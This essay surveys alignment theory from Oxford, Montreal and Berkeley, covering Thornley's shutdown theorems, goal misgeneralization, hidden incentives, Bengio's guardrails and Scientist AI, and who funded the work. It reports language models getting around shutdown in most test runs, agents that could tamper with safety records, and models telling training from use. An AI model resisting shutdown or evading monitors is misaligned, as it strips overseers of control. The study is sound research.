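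The method requires a correct diagram and can't compare the strength of two incentives. But designers often know what affects what before they know any of the numbers. The mathematics comes from decision analysis and Judea Pearl's work on causality. Everitt and colleagues also apply the method to racial bias in a system that predicts students' grades. *Human Control* (2023) uses such diagrams for the shutdown problem. It distinguishes a machine's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which also requires any subagents to stop.

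### Agents that care about their off switch

Soares and colleagues had looked for a scoring function that would stop a machine from interfering with its shutdown button. In *The shutdown problem* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Thornley instead asked what follows from a few general assumptions about an agent's preferences.

Thornley's agent can leave the button alone, make it less likely that anyone presses it, or make it more likely. His assumptions about the agent sound harmless. For instance, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It also cares about interfering with the button only because of what happens afterwards. Thornley proved that such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

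Suppose a robot gets 10 points for carrying on and 0 for shutting down, and people will press its shutdown button with probability 1/2. If the robot leaves the button alone, it gets 5 points on average. If it can cut the probability to 1/10, it gets 9 on average by doing so.

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley also proved that a more patient agent will give up more to manipulate the shutdown button. For example, a robot with discount factor γ that expects 1 point at every future step values those points at γ/(1 − γ) in total, which is 9 points if γ is 0.9 and 99 if γ is 0.99. The more patient robot would therefore give up 11 times as much to avoid certain shutdown.

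As a remedy, Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Such an agent would prefer a ten-minute trajectory with five coins to one with four, but would have no preference between either of these and a two-minute trajectory with one coin.

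The agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, and it has to treat them as incomparable rather than equally good. If one coin in two minutes were exactly as good as four coins in ten minutes, and also exactly as good as five coins in ten minutes, then four and five coins would be equally good, and the agent would have no reason to collect the fifth. A person might similarly have no preference between becoming a violinist and becoming a surgeon, and still have none if surgeons got a small pay rise.

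Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility but ignores how likely each possible length of its run is. Suppose a robot will collect 2 coins if people switch it off early and 5 if they don't, and blocking the switch costs 1 coin. If it blocks the switch, it gets 1 coin in a short run and 4 in a long one, which is worse in both cases. It therefore leaves the switch alone, even if blocking would make a long run much more likely.

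In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried to train agents of this kind. Their reward function penalizes an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, to teach it to vary the length at random. They tested this in small grid worlds where agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. The agents learned to vary the length at random and still collected nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

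In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this remedy makes agents much less useful. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. If it chooses each length half the time, it averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent keeps going and gets 100. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness omits this loss because it compares the agent's result only with the best possible result for a run of the same length. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues are aware of this.

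This drawback is hard to avoid without losing the benefit. An agent that would press a button to get more time for collecting coins also has a reason to stop people from taking that time away. Whether the drawback is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad doubts that Thornley's theorem is much help in estimating that.

He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when he asks. In his view, the theorem describes only what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so an agent that wants to avoid disaster may now prefer to stop, as in the off-switch game. The agent may also care about respecting the request, in which case Thornley's assumption that it has no view about interfering with the button is false.

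Some evidence from language models fits this reply. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a set of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When a team at DeepMind made the instruction clearer by explaining how to comply, the three models it tested stopped resisting. As Thorstad points out, nothing important was at stake in these tests.

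His reply works only for agents that already give substantial weight to what people want. He accepts this, and asks anyone who expects agents to lack that concern to explain why. But people bred dogs for obedience over thousands of years, and a shutdown button matters most when training has failed to produce an obedient machine.

### Institutes and departments

Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute until it closed. Armstrong worked there and also had a post at MIRI. Mindermann's paper lists him at the University of Toronto, but he did the work at the Future of Humanity Institute. Thornley wrote both of his papers at the Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford research centre, which also published working papers by Tarsney.

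Skalse and Carey list only the University of Oxford as their affiliation on their papers. This suggests they worked in ordinary departments, though it doesn't rule out ties to an institute. Most of their co-authors were at other institutions. Skalse worked with researchers at Cambridge and at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and Carey with researchers at DeepMind and in Toronto.

The Future of Humanity Institute was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. According to the institute's closing statement, the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, after nineteen years at Oxford. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes a final report in which Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's researchers, described a "gradual suffocation". These are the institute's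 own accounts, but if they are right, its growth after 2020 depended more on the faculty's permission than on donations.

Oxford's recent work on shutdown is spread across more institutions. Thornley published his remedy as an Oxford working paper in 2025, but he was at MIT by April 2026 and revised the paper that July. Cullen, the first author of the training paper, gives an address in Oxford's engineering department. The other authors include researchers at University College London, Imperial College London and New College of Florida, and one with no institution.

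## What alignment theory came from Montreal?

Some of Skalse's co-authors worked at Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Yoshua Bengio led for many years. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, helped to found modern deep learning and is the most cited computer scientist in the world. Researchers connected with Mila have produced two lines of conceptual work. David Krueger began the first at Mila and continued it at Cambridge, studying how a machine can come to pursue goals its designers did not intend. In 2023 Bengio began the second, on whether a powerful machine could do without goals.

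### A recommender that changes its readers

Everitt and colleagues' diagrams show when a recommender could gain by changing its users' opinions. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learning algorithm would actually do so. For example, a news recommender that has to predict clicks gains if inflammatory stories drive moderate readers away, because the remaining audience is easier to predict.

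Krueger and colleagues call such a change auto-induced distributional shift because the algorithm itself alters the data it later receives. The shift isn't always bad. For example, an effective collision alarm makes its own predictions false by helping to prevent the crashes it predicts.

They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner would not learn to act on it, however long it trained. For example, a recommender that learns only from the current click may never discover that driving readers away raises its later reward. The danger is that an engineer who doesn't know about the incentive may reveal it to the learner by changing something else.

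To test for this, they had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but loses a full point in the next round. An agent with a discount factor of 0 ignores the next round, so it should defect every time. Cooperation counts as failure in this test because it means the agent is giving up reward now to improve its future circumstances.

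Ordinary learning algorithms passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although neither the rewards nor the discount factor had changed. An agent that happened to cooperate soon faced better conditions and scored well, so the training process made more copies of it.

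This happened even when the method compared the copies after every round, which left no time for cooperation to bring a reward between comparisons. The likely reason is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so cooperation correlates with high scores. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action brings, made the same mistake without a population of copies. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

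One remedy, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another agent benefits from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation almost to its ordinary level, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping didn't work on a simulated news site where readers grew more interested in whatever type of article they saw at the top of the page, and came back more often if they liked it. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of readers narrowed faster. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Krueger and colleagues built both effects on readers into the simulation, so the results are evidence that the choice of training method matters, but they don't show how much real recommenders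 change people. The paper is a preprint with no conference or journal listed.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin even though it had a good reward function, which gave 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The paper appeared in 2022 at ICML, a leading peer-reviewed machine learning conference. Langosco and Krueger were at Cambridge, and Krueger joined the project after the first preprint. No author lists Mila as an affiliation, so the paper's link to Montreal is through Krueger.

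In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent outside its training conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Unlike in reward hacking, the reward function is correct and the agent scores badly on it.

In a simple case, a mouse in a maze game learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the experimenters put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner. In another maze, an agent that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

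Agents can also come to pursue a means for its own sake. In a third game, they earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the ratio was reversed, the agents still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The ideas for this game and the cheese maze came from posts on the Alignment Forum.

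Langosco and colleagues also needed a way to tell a wrong goal from incompetence. They take a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and moves that a policy produces, and compare two explanations of it. Either the policy is pursuing some reward function R, or it is a "device" that follows some fixed rule d without aiming at anything:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the prior probability of each R or d. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in new conditions and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. In a small grid world, a policy that always walked to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. For a policy that had memorized its route and got stuck when it started somewhere else, the probability was about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and it is hard to say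 which goals have a high prior probability.

An agent that goes wrong may not be pursuing a single goal. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose moves and another that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. When the experimenters made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. This counts against Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training gives an agent one goal.

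More varied training helps a great deal. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. When Rohin Shah and others replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success even when every training coin was at the end, using an agent that kept learning on the new levels without reward information. The first two fixes are easy for a coin because the designers know that its position matters, but the owner of the coffee robot would have had to think of the vase beforehand.

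### What makes a system an agent?

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. Chan was at Mila, as were three of his 21 co-authors, while 14 were at Cambridge, including Krueger and Langosco. The paper appeared at FAccT, a peer-reviewed conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, where most research is about harms from existing systems. In their account, a system is more of an agent the more it has of four features:

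- It can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- It affects the world without a person in between.
- It acts as if someone had designed it to achieve a measurable objective.
- It makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions that reach far ahead.

A program that compiles a whole literature review from a topic is therefore more of an agent than a search engine is. A factory robot may work for weeks without an operator, but it affects only the product in front of it, so they call it autonomous without calling it an agent.

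Chan and colleagues expect more agentic systems to cause delayed and system-wide harms, reduce collective control over decisions, and give more power to a few people. Some people object that calling software an agent excuses those who built it, but Chan and colleagues reply that an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm.

They offer definitions and arguments but no theorems. They also cite Krueger's work on hidden incentives as evidence that even a simple predictor can become more of an agent, depending on how people train it, which is a problem for Bengio's later proposal.

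### The most worried theory that still fits the facts

Bengio was the lead signatory of an open letter that asked companies to pause work on their most powerful models for six months. The companies didn't pause, and in spring 2024, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, he began the work that led to his nonprofit, LawZero. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines how a guardrail could block an agent's dangerous actions when nobody knows for certain how the world works. The paper appeared at UAI 2025, a peer-reviewed conference on reasoning under uncertainty, according to the publication list of co-author Damiano Fornasiere.

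They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold rival theories, one of which is true. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the majority may overrule the member whose theory is true. Listening to the most worried member avoids this, but then anyone with a far-fetched theory could block any action. So the guardrail should follow the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

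Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to mix two cleaning products and has three theories about what would happen. The posterior is the probability of each theory given everything the robot has observed.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The products add up to an average risk of 6.2%, so a guardrail that allows risks below 10% would let the robot go ahead, even though the real risk is 50% if C is true. The cautious bound is the highest risk under any plausible theory, which is 50% if C counts as plausible and 2% if it doesn't.

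The plausibility rule ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. C has a posterior of 0.1 and the total is 1, so the guardrail keeps it if α is at most 0.1.

The choice of α determines the strength of the guarantee. Because the true theory generated the data, its posterior probability is unlikely to fall very far. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never drops below δ times its starting value. If α is smaller than that product, then with the same probability the true theory stays on the list and the real risk can't exceed the cautious bound.

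If A, B and C each started with a probability of 1/3, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The guardrail then keeps C, and the bound is 0.5. Raising α just above 0.1 removes C and lowers the bound to 0.02, but the theorem guarantees that bound with a probability slightly less than 70%.

If the observations are independent samples from an unchanging source, the guardrail can use a simpler rule. It picks the theory with the largest product, here C, and uses that theory's estimate of the risk. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proved that, with enough data, this estimate is never lower than the real risk. If C is false, its posterior shrinks as data come in, and when it falls to about 1%, the guardrail switches to A or B. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, and both results require the true theory to be among the candidates.

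They tested the guardrails on a game in which an agent chooses repeatedly among ten options and the game explodes if a reward is too high. Over 10,000 games, a very small α prevented nearly all explosions by rejecting nearly every action, so the agent earned little. An α close to 1 let most actions through and led to frequent explosions. At values in between, the cautious guardrail did slightly better or slightly worse than one that used the average risk. So the benefit of caution is mainly the guarantee, and in this game the agent lost a lot of reward to get it.

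The approach can block an agent's first attempt to tamper with its own safety records. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm happens, and another predicts only whether a sensor records it. The two fit the data equally well as long as the sensor works, so the guardrail keeps both if α is small enough. It can then block the attempt if tampering is a harm under the first theory.

### Scientist AI

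A guardrail of this kind needs a trustworthy source of probabilities. Bengio and twelve colleagues proposed building one, called Scientist AI, in the preprint *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain and predict the world but have no goals. People could use it for research and as a guardrail for other AI systems. On 3 June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero to develop the idea, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*.

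*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a preprint by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest argument that such a predictor would be safe. The argument has three main parts.

The first is to change the training data so that the predictor doesn't learn to imitate people. A sentence from the Flat Earth Society becomes a record that the society made a certain claim in a certain year. The predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true, since its truth is one possible explanation of why somebody made it. This lets users ask what is true instead of what a person would say.

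The second is a rule that nothing the predictor causes after its release may influence which predictor training produces. The rule excludes rewards for good outcomes. It also excludes choosing between saved versions by how well they did in use, which could have the same effect as Krueger's population-based training.

The third is to leave any action to separate code that people can inspect. This code uses the predictor as a guardrail and withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted probability of harm too much.

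Bengio, Richardson and colleagues then prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

When all possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply a group's share. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

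The inequality is close to simple arithmetic, and most of the argument is about why C and R should be small. They argue that a predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and that few possible predictors would do that by accident. Training gives those few no advantage because it never rewards an answer for its consequences.

Turner and colleagues counted reward functions to argue that most of them favour staying switched on, and this is a similar count with a reassuring result. It has the same weakness, because a count doesn't determine what training will select. The CoinRun agents got no reward for reaching the end of a level without the coin, but they learned to run there because that behaviour was easier to learn and had always worked. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues allow for accidental effects of this kind in C, but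 they haven't measured C, only argued that it is small. In its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the paper proposes experiments to test them.

### Objections and replies

Scientist AI would have to compute a posterior over every causal model of the world that can be written as a program, which is much harder than computing one over three theories. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues listed this among six open problems and suggested training a neural network to estimate the posterior. The 2026 reply is that the claims about accuracy hold only with unlimited data and computing power, so the system should leave wide safety margins and decline to answer when very unsure. Approximation errors also don't give the predictor a motive to steer the world.

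That is a good answer to the worry about hidden goals. But an honest predictor could still be wrong about a risk, and the 2026 argument explicitly excludes honest mistakes. An agent might learn to look for these mistakes, since the 2024 paper raises the possibility of an agent finding loopholes in the risk estimates.

A predictor might also know things that it doesn't report, which alignment researchers call the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Scientist AI is supposed to state the reasons for difficult predictions in ordinary language and give each reason a probability, so that training penalizes reasons that don't support the conclusion. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues concede that this doesn't reveal beliefs the system can't put into words. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that a complete solution is unnecessary because such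 a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie.

People will also want to build agents on top of the predictor, and the 2026 safety case doesn't cover them. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how this might work: a separate program receives a goal and proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, and the predictor forecasts the consequences. The combined system has a goal, so Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals applies again. Bengio replies that the agent's goal is at least explicit. The system's safety still depends on the guardrail estimating harm correctly. LawZero says it is now working on such agents.

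The commercial objection is that companies want AI systems that do things. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio accepts that most leading laboratories are still betting on agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs. He answers that people can get the benefits of AI in science without agents, and that a company could use Scientist AI to monitor the agents it already has.

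He also believes that the monitor must be at least as intelligent as the agent it watches, which makes it expensive. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports his plan to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at full scale. The 2026 design makes this harder, because the predictor can't start from an existing language model. In mid-2026 LawZero had about 25 researchers and hoped to have about 70 by the end of the year.

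LawZero also published a non-technical overview in 2026, *The Scientist AI: safe by design, by not desiring*. It describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and proposes increasing intelligence while limiting the other two. In an experiment on existing language models, LawZero researchers blanked out some of a model's internal activity or added random noise to it while the model processed a particular sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered with perfect accuracy, and they could learn from a few examples to tell blanking from noise. Developers sometimes use blanking in training and noise when a model is in use, so a model might be able to tell whether it is in training.

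## Who paid for this work, and how close were its authors to the forums?

Bengio published his first paper on guardrails the year before he launched his nonprofit, LawZero. Grant pages, slides and a conference programme date the funding and ideas behind the Berkeley papers and the power-seeking theorems to within a few months.

Acknowledgments can mislead about who funded the idea behind a paper, because authors thank whoever is supporting them when they finish, which may be a year or more after they had the idea. Three of the funders below have not been mentioned yet. Berkeley Deep Drive is a university centre for research on self-driving cars. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a nonprofit that provides staff and services to university research groups. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants from donations pooled by effective altruists.

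| Work | Universities | Venue | Funders named | Ties to forums and nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, assistance games | Berkeley | NeurIPS 2016 | DARPA, National Science Foundation; a later version adds Berkeley Deep Drive, CHAI and the Future of Life Institute | Two of the authors spoke at MIRI in 2016 |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, off-switch game | Berkeley | IJCAI 2017 | CHAI, Open Philanthropy, Berkeley Deep Drive, Future of Life Institute, National Science Foundation | Took its problem partly from MIRI; talk at MIRI in June 2016 |
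| Turner and colleagues, power-seeking | Oregon State, Berkeley, Mississippi State | NeurIPS 2021 | CHAI, BERI, Long-Term Future Fund, National Science Foundation | LessWrong post in December 2019 |
| Carey, incorrigibility | Oxford | AI, Ethics, and Society 2018 | MIRI | Takes up MIRI's shutdown problem |

### Berkeley before August 2016

The acknowledgments in the paper on assistance games changed a lot between versions. In a version from mid-2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thank only two sources of money, both public: a DARPA programme called Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery, and the National Science Foundation fellowship that supported Hadfield-Menell as a graduate student. The later list includes CHAI and the Future of Life Institute, and someone who read only that list would think philanthropy had helped pay for the idea from the start.

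But the mid-2016 version already has the definition of the game, the proof that a single coordinator's problem can replace it, the example with paperclips and staples, and the experiment with a robot on a grid. It lacks the follow-up about how competent the robot should expect the human to be. CHAI didn't exist until Open Philanthropy funded it that August.

The mid-2016 version cites 28 works, none of them from MIRI or a forum. Bostrom's 2014 book comes closest. Judging by its name, the DARPA programme was about scientific discovery in general, which suggests that the group could study alignment with money not set aside for it.

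The paper isn't a clear example of theory produced without donors, though. The Future of Life Institute made its first grants in 2015, and according to Open Philanthropy, Russell had about $340,000 from it in August 2016, more than the roughly $280,000 he had from DARPA. The institute's money may therefore have paid for some of the time spent on the paper, even though the mid-2016 acknowledgments don't mention it.

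The published acknowledgments for the off-switch game, which name both CHAI and Open Philanthropy, are even more misleading about the order of events. Hadfield-Menell presented the main results on 8 June 2016, two months before the grant. The abstract of his talk lists results for a rational human, for a robot with no uncertainty and for normally distributed beliefs, and his slides, *The Off Switch*, give a theorem for each. The slides also cite a theorem from the assistance-game paper, so that work was public by then too. At most, Open Philanthropy's money helped the group revise and publish results it already had.

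### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy's August 2016 grant was $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. Russell had about $2.1 million in other research money, but $1.5 million of that was a ten-year grant from the Leverhulme Trust, and most of the total was already committed or soon would be. He thought a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. He had also applied for a National Science Foundation grant of $7 million to $10 million over ten years, which, if he had won it, would have provided nearly as much public money per year as Open Philanthropy gave.

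Open Philanthropy listed topics that the centre might study. They included how to learn people's values from several kinds of evidence, such as text and video, and how to write a reward function using concepts like "health" and "death", which people can only partly define and a machine can only partly observe. Other topics were the inconsistency of human values and the trade-offs between different people's interests. Much of this continues the work on inverse reinforcement learning that Russell had begun in the 1990s, so the list reads more like his plans than a donor's instructions.

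The donor had more influence on the form of the work. It had talked to Russell several times about supporting his research, but began to discuss a new centre in concrete terms only after deciding to make AI risk a major priority for 2016. It had the impression that successful efforts to build new fields very often included new academic centres. It hoped that CHAI would make the subject easier for newcomers to enter and let researchers who already cared about it spend more time on it. It was fairly cautious about the outcome, giving a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the donor's technical advisers.

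In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $200,000 over two years for CHAI's graduate students and postdocs. In 2021 it renewed the original grant for another five years to expand research and student training, more than doubling the amount to $11,955,246.

Some of the money for CHAI went to BERI instead of the university. Open Philanthropy made the first such grant, of $403,890, because universities often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017). BERI had already done web development and organized events for CHAI, and with the grant it could hire people such as software developers and research illustrators. Open Philanthropy gave BERI another $705,000 in November 2019 and says part of it paid for machine learning researchers on BERI's staff. It later gave BERI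 $1,126,160 for a computing cluster for CHAI and a part-time administrator to help run it.

These six grants add up to about $19.9 million, not counting another to BERI in January 2019. None was for a particular theorem or model. The donor also continued to support the same people in their own groups, giving $775,000 for Dragan's laboratory at Berkeley and, through BERI, $30,000 for the group Hadfield-Menell now leads at MIT.

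### Three weeks at MIRI

Hadfield-Menell gave his June talk at MIRI's offices in downtown Berkeley, as part of a series that MIRI and Bostrom's institute ran together from 27 May to 17 June 2016. The programme, on MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* page, lists Russell as speaking on the opening day about why AI research should aim at provably beneficial systems. It also lists him for corrigibility, one of the second week's topics. Critch, who later moved to CHAI and became an author of the power-seeking paper, is listed as a MIRI researcher.

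Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute reported that more than 50 people from 25 institutions came, with about 15 present on an average day, and that some who had never met began working together. The hosts had an interest in calling the event a success, but the programme shows a mixed group. Alan Fern of Oregon State University spoke on the first day. He had led the earlier work on machines that help with a hidden goal, which the Berkeley group extended. Bart Selman and Michael Wellman also gave talks. Open Philanthropy named both professors among Russell's partners in CHAI that August.

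The slides give more detail on what the Berkeley group took from MIRI. Hadfield-Menell used the definition of a corrigible agent from Soares and colleagues almost word for word. He objected to their idea of making the agent indifferent to being shut down, because an indifferent agent has no incentive to keep its off switch working. He proposed instead to give up the fixed reward function and have the robot play the game that his group had already defined. MIRI had therefore provided a precise statement of the problem and a failed solution, but the model and the proofs came from Berkeley.

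All of this contact was with a nonprofit rather than a forum. Universities also use talks, weekend workshops and free lunches to bring researchers together. The series didn't require a website, but it did need someone willing to host three weeks on the safety of very advanced AI, and in 2016 the hosts were MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

Russell (2017) was open about these connections, listing the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute on a slide about CHAI, alongside the National Science Foundation, DARPA and two professional societies. In the same talk, he said that one bad reason for ignoring the risks of AI was that mentioning them might hurt funding, and he compared this to nuclear power, tobacco and global warming. If researchers did think this way, a donor who wanted to hear about the risks would have changed what researchers felt able to say,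 even if the donor didn't pay for the proofs.

Hadfield-Menell remembers similar pressure from peer review. He told Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, that the assistance-game paper was partly motivated by the question of how well people could ever communicate their goals to much more advanced systems. He said this motivation could not have got past reviewers in 2015. The pressure can't have been overwhelming, because the paper's introduction mentions the long-term future of AI and its relationship to humanity.

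In the same interview he gave reasons to study assistance games that would appeal to funders with no interest in existential risk. For example, a company like Facebook could give its recommender systems richer goals than measurements of what users do. He didn't think building today's systems as assistance games would by itself do much to reduce existential risk, but he expected the long-term benefits to grow out of the short-term ones. That fits the acknowledgments, which list DARPA and a centre for self-driving cars alongside donors worried about superintelligence.

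### A student, a forum and $30,000

Turner came to alignment through LessWrong. In early 2019 he was a third-year doctoral student supporting himself as a teaching assistant, and he asked the Long-Term Future Fund to support him for one or more terms so that he could spend more time on alignment. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) report records a grant of $30,000, about half a percent of what CHAI had received in 2016. The fund paid it in March, nine months before Turner made the power-seeking theorems public.

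The grant came before the theorems, but Turner hadn't applied to work on them. He proposed a thesis on corrigibility and on mild optimization, the problem of getting a machine to pursue a goal without going to extremes. To show what he could do, he described his earlier work on impact measures, which are rules meant to keep a machine from changing the world more than its task requires. Under a good one, a machine told to make paperclips would stop after a few thousand. Turner had designed his own impact measure the summer before, based on how well an agent can achieve its goals. His definition of power uses an idealized version of the same quantity, so the idea behind the theorems is older than the grant.

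Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote the fund's explanation of the grant. He thought impact measures were very unlikely to bring much progress on what he saw as the core problems, and he asked readers not to take the grant as an endorsement of Turner's direction. But Turner's way of working impressed him. Turner had read mathematics textbooks and reviewed them on LessWrong, asked in public what he should study, and written up his own ideas early enough for others to criticize them. Habryka added that he probably would not have recommended the grant if alignment researchers he trusted had not been excited about the work.

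Here the donor clearly chose a person and left the topic to him. Turner's forum posts also served as his references for the grant, which makes it hard to separate the claim that the work needed forums from the claim that it needed philanthropy. Others were in that position too. In the same round, Alex Zhu, another of the fund's managers, recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers and left MIRI researchers to assess their work.

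In December 2019 Turner published the preprint together with a LessWrong post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He thanked CHAI, BERI and the fund for making the work possible, Shah and Critch for detailed criticism, and 16 other people for comments on two drafts of the post. Logan Smith, who became the paper's second author, had written the code that calculates power in small examples.

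The comments under the post resemble good peer review. John Wentworth objected that an ordinary Markov decision process treats the whole world as a single block, which makes it hard to say what a resource is or how two agents could compete for one. Turner agreed, and wrote that academic reviewers rarely understood his papers so clearly. Critch asked what exactly was "converging" in instrumental convergence, and Turner changed his terminology as a result.

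Turner spent several hundred hours over the year after the criticism extending the results and rewriting the paper, but the NeurIPS version still uses Markov decision processes as its model. By July 2021 he had removed the early theorems' assumption that rewards in different states were independent and drawn from the same distribution. Two years later, in a note added at the top of the post, he called the results correct in a narrow technical sense but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because of how they treat reward functions.

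The published paper's acknowledgments show how small the field was. Turner and his co-authors thank 29 people by name for feedback, including Hadfield-Menell, Carey, Krakovna, Emmons and Laidlaw, who all wrote other papers discussed above. The only public funding they acknowledge is the National Science Foundation's support for Tadepalli.

### Oxford and Montreal

Oxford's authors were at least as close to MIRI as Berkeley's. MIRI employed Armstrong and paid for Carey's paper. Armstrong also spoke at the 2016 series about designing machines to have little effect on the world, a problem close to the one Turner later worked on.

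The same programme also connects the three groups described above, because within three days MIRI heard from someone with later or forthcoming work in each. Hadfield-Menell spoke on 8 June. On 9 June, Jan Leike of the Future of Humanity Institute, who later worked with Krueger on hidden incentives, spoke about agents in unknown environments. On 10 June, Tom Everitt of the Australian National University, who became the first author of the paper on reading incentives from diagrams, spoke about how to stop a learning machine from tampering with its own reward signal.

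The Long-Term Future Fund paid for some of the community around the research in Montreal. In the round that supported Turner, it gave $10,000 to Orpheus Lummis, who planned to study AI safety before starting a doctorate and to take part in a reading group Krueger already ran at Mila. Habryka liked the prospect of a larger alignment community in the city, but was less confident about this grant than about any other he recommended that round. He worried that young researchers on a conventional academic path would go straight into making AI more capable, and thought paid time for study might prevent it.

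Bengio needed much less help of this kind. He was a professor with a famous laboratory and could get a hearing for a new idea without posting it on a forum. LawZero needs outside money mainly because it wants to train a large predictor from scratch. The guardrail theorems needed a few researchers' time and enough computing power to simulate a simple game.

### Hours or ideas?

The objection that the "academic" label means very little is largely right for Turner's and Carey's papers. Turner's university employed him and a conference reviewed his paper, but effective altruists' donations funded his time to think, people on LessWrong criticized his drafts, and the question came from Omohundro and Bostrom. Carey worked at Oxford, but both his problem and his funding came from MIRI.

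The connection to the forums is much weaker for assistance games. Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, two years before the organization that became MIRI existed and eleven years before LessWrong. The mathematics is also academic, and a researcher with no interest in the forums would recognize nearly everything in the paper.

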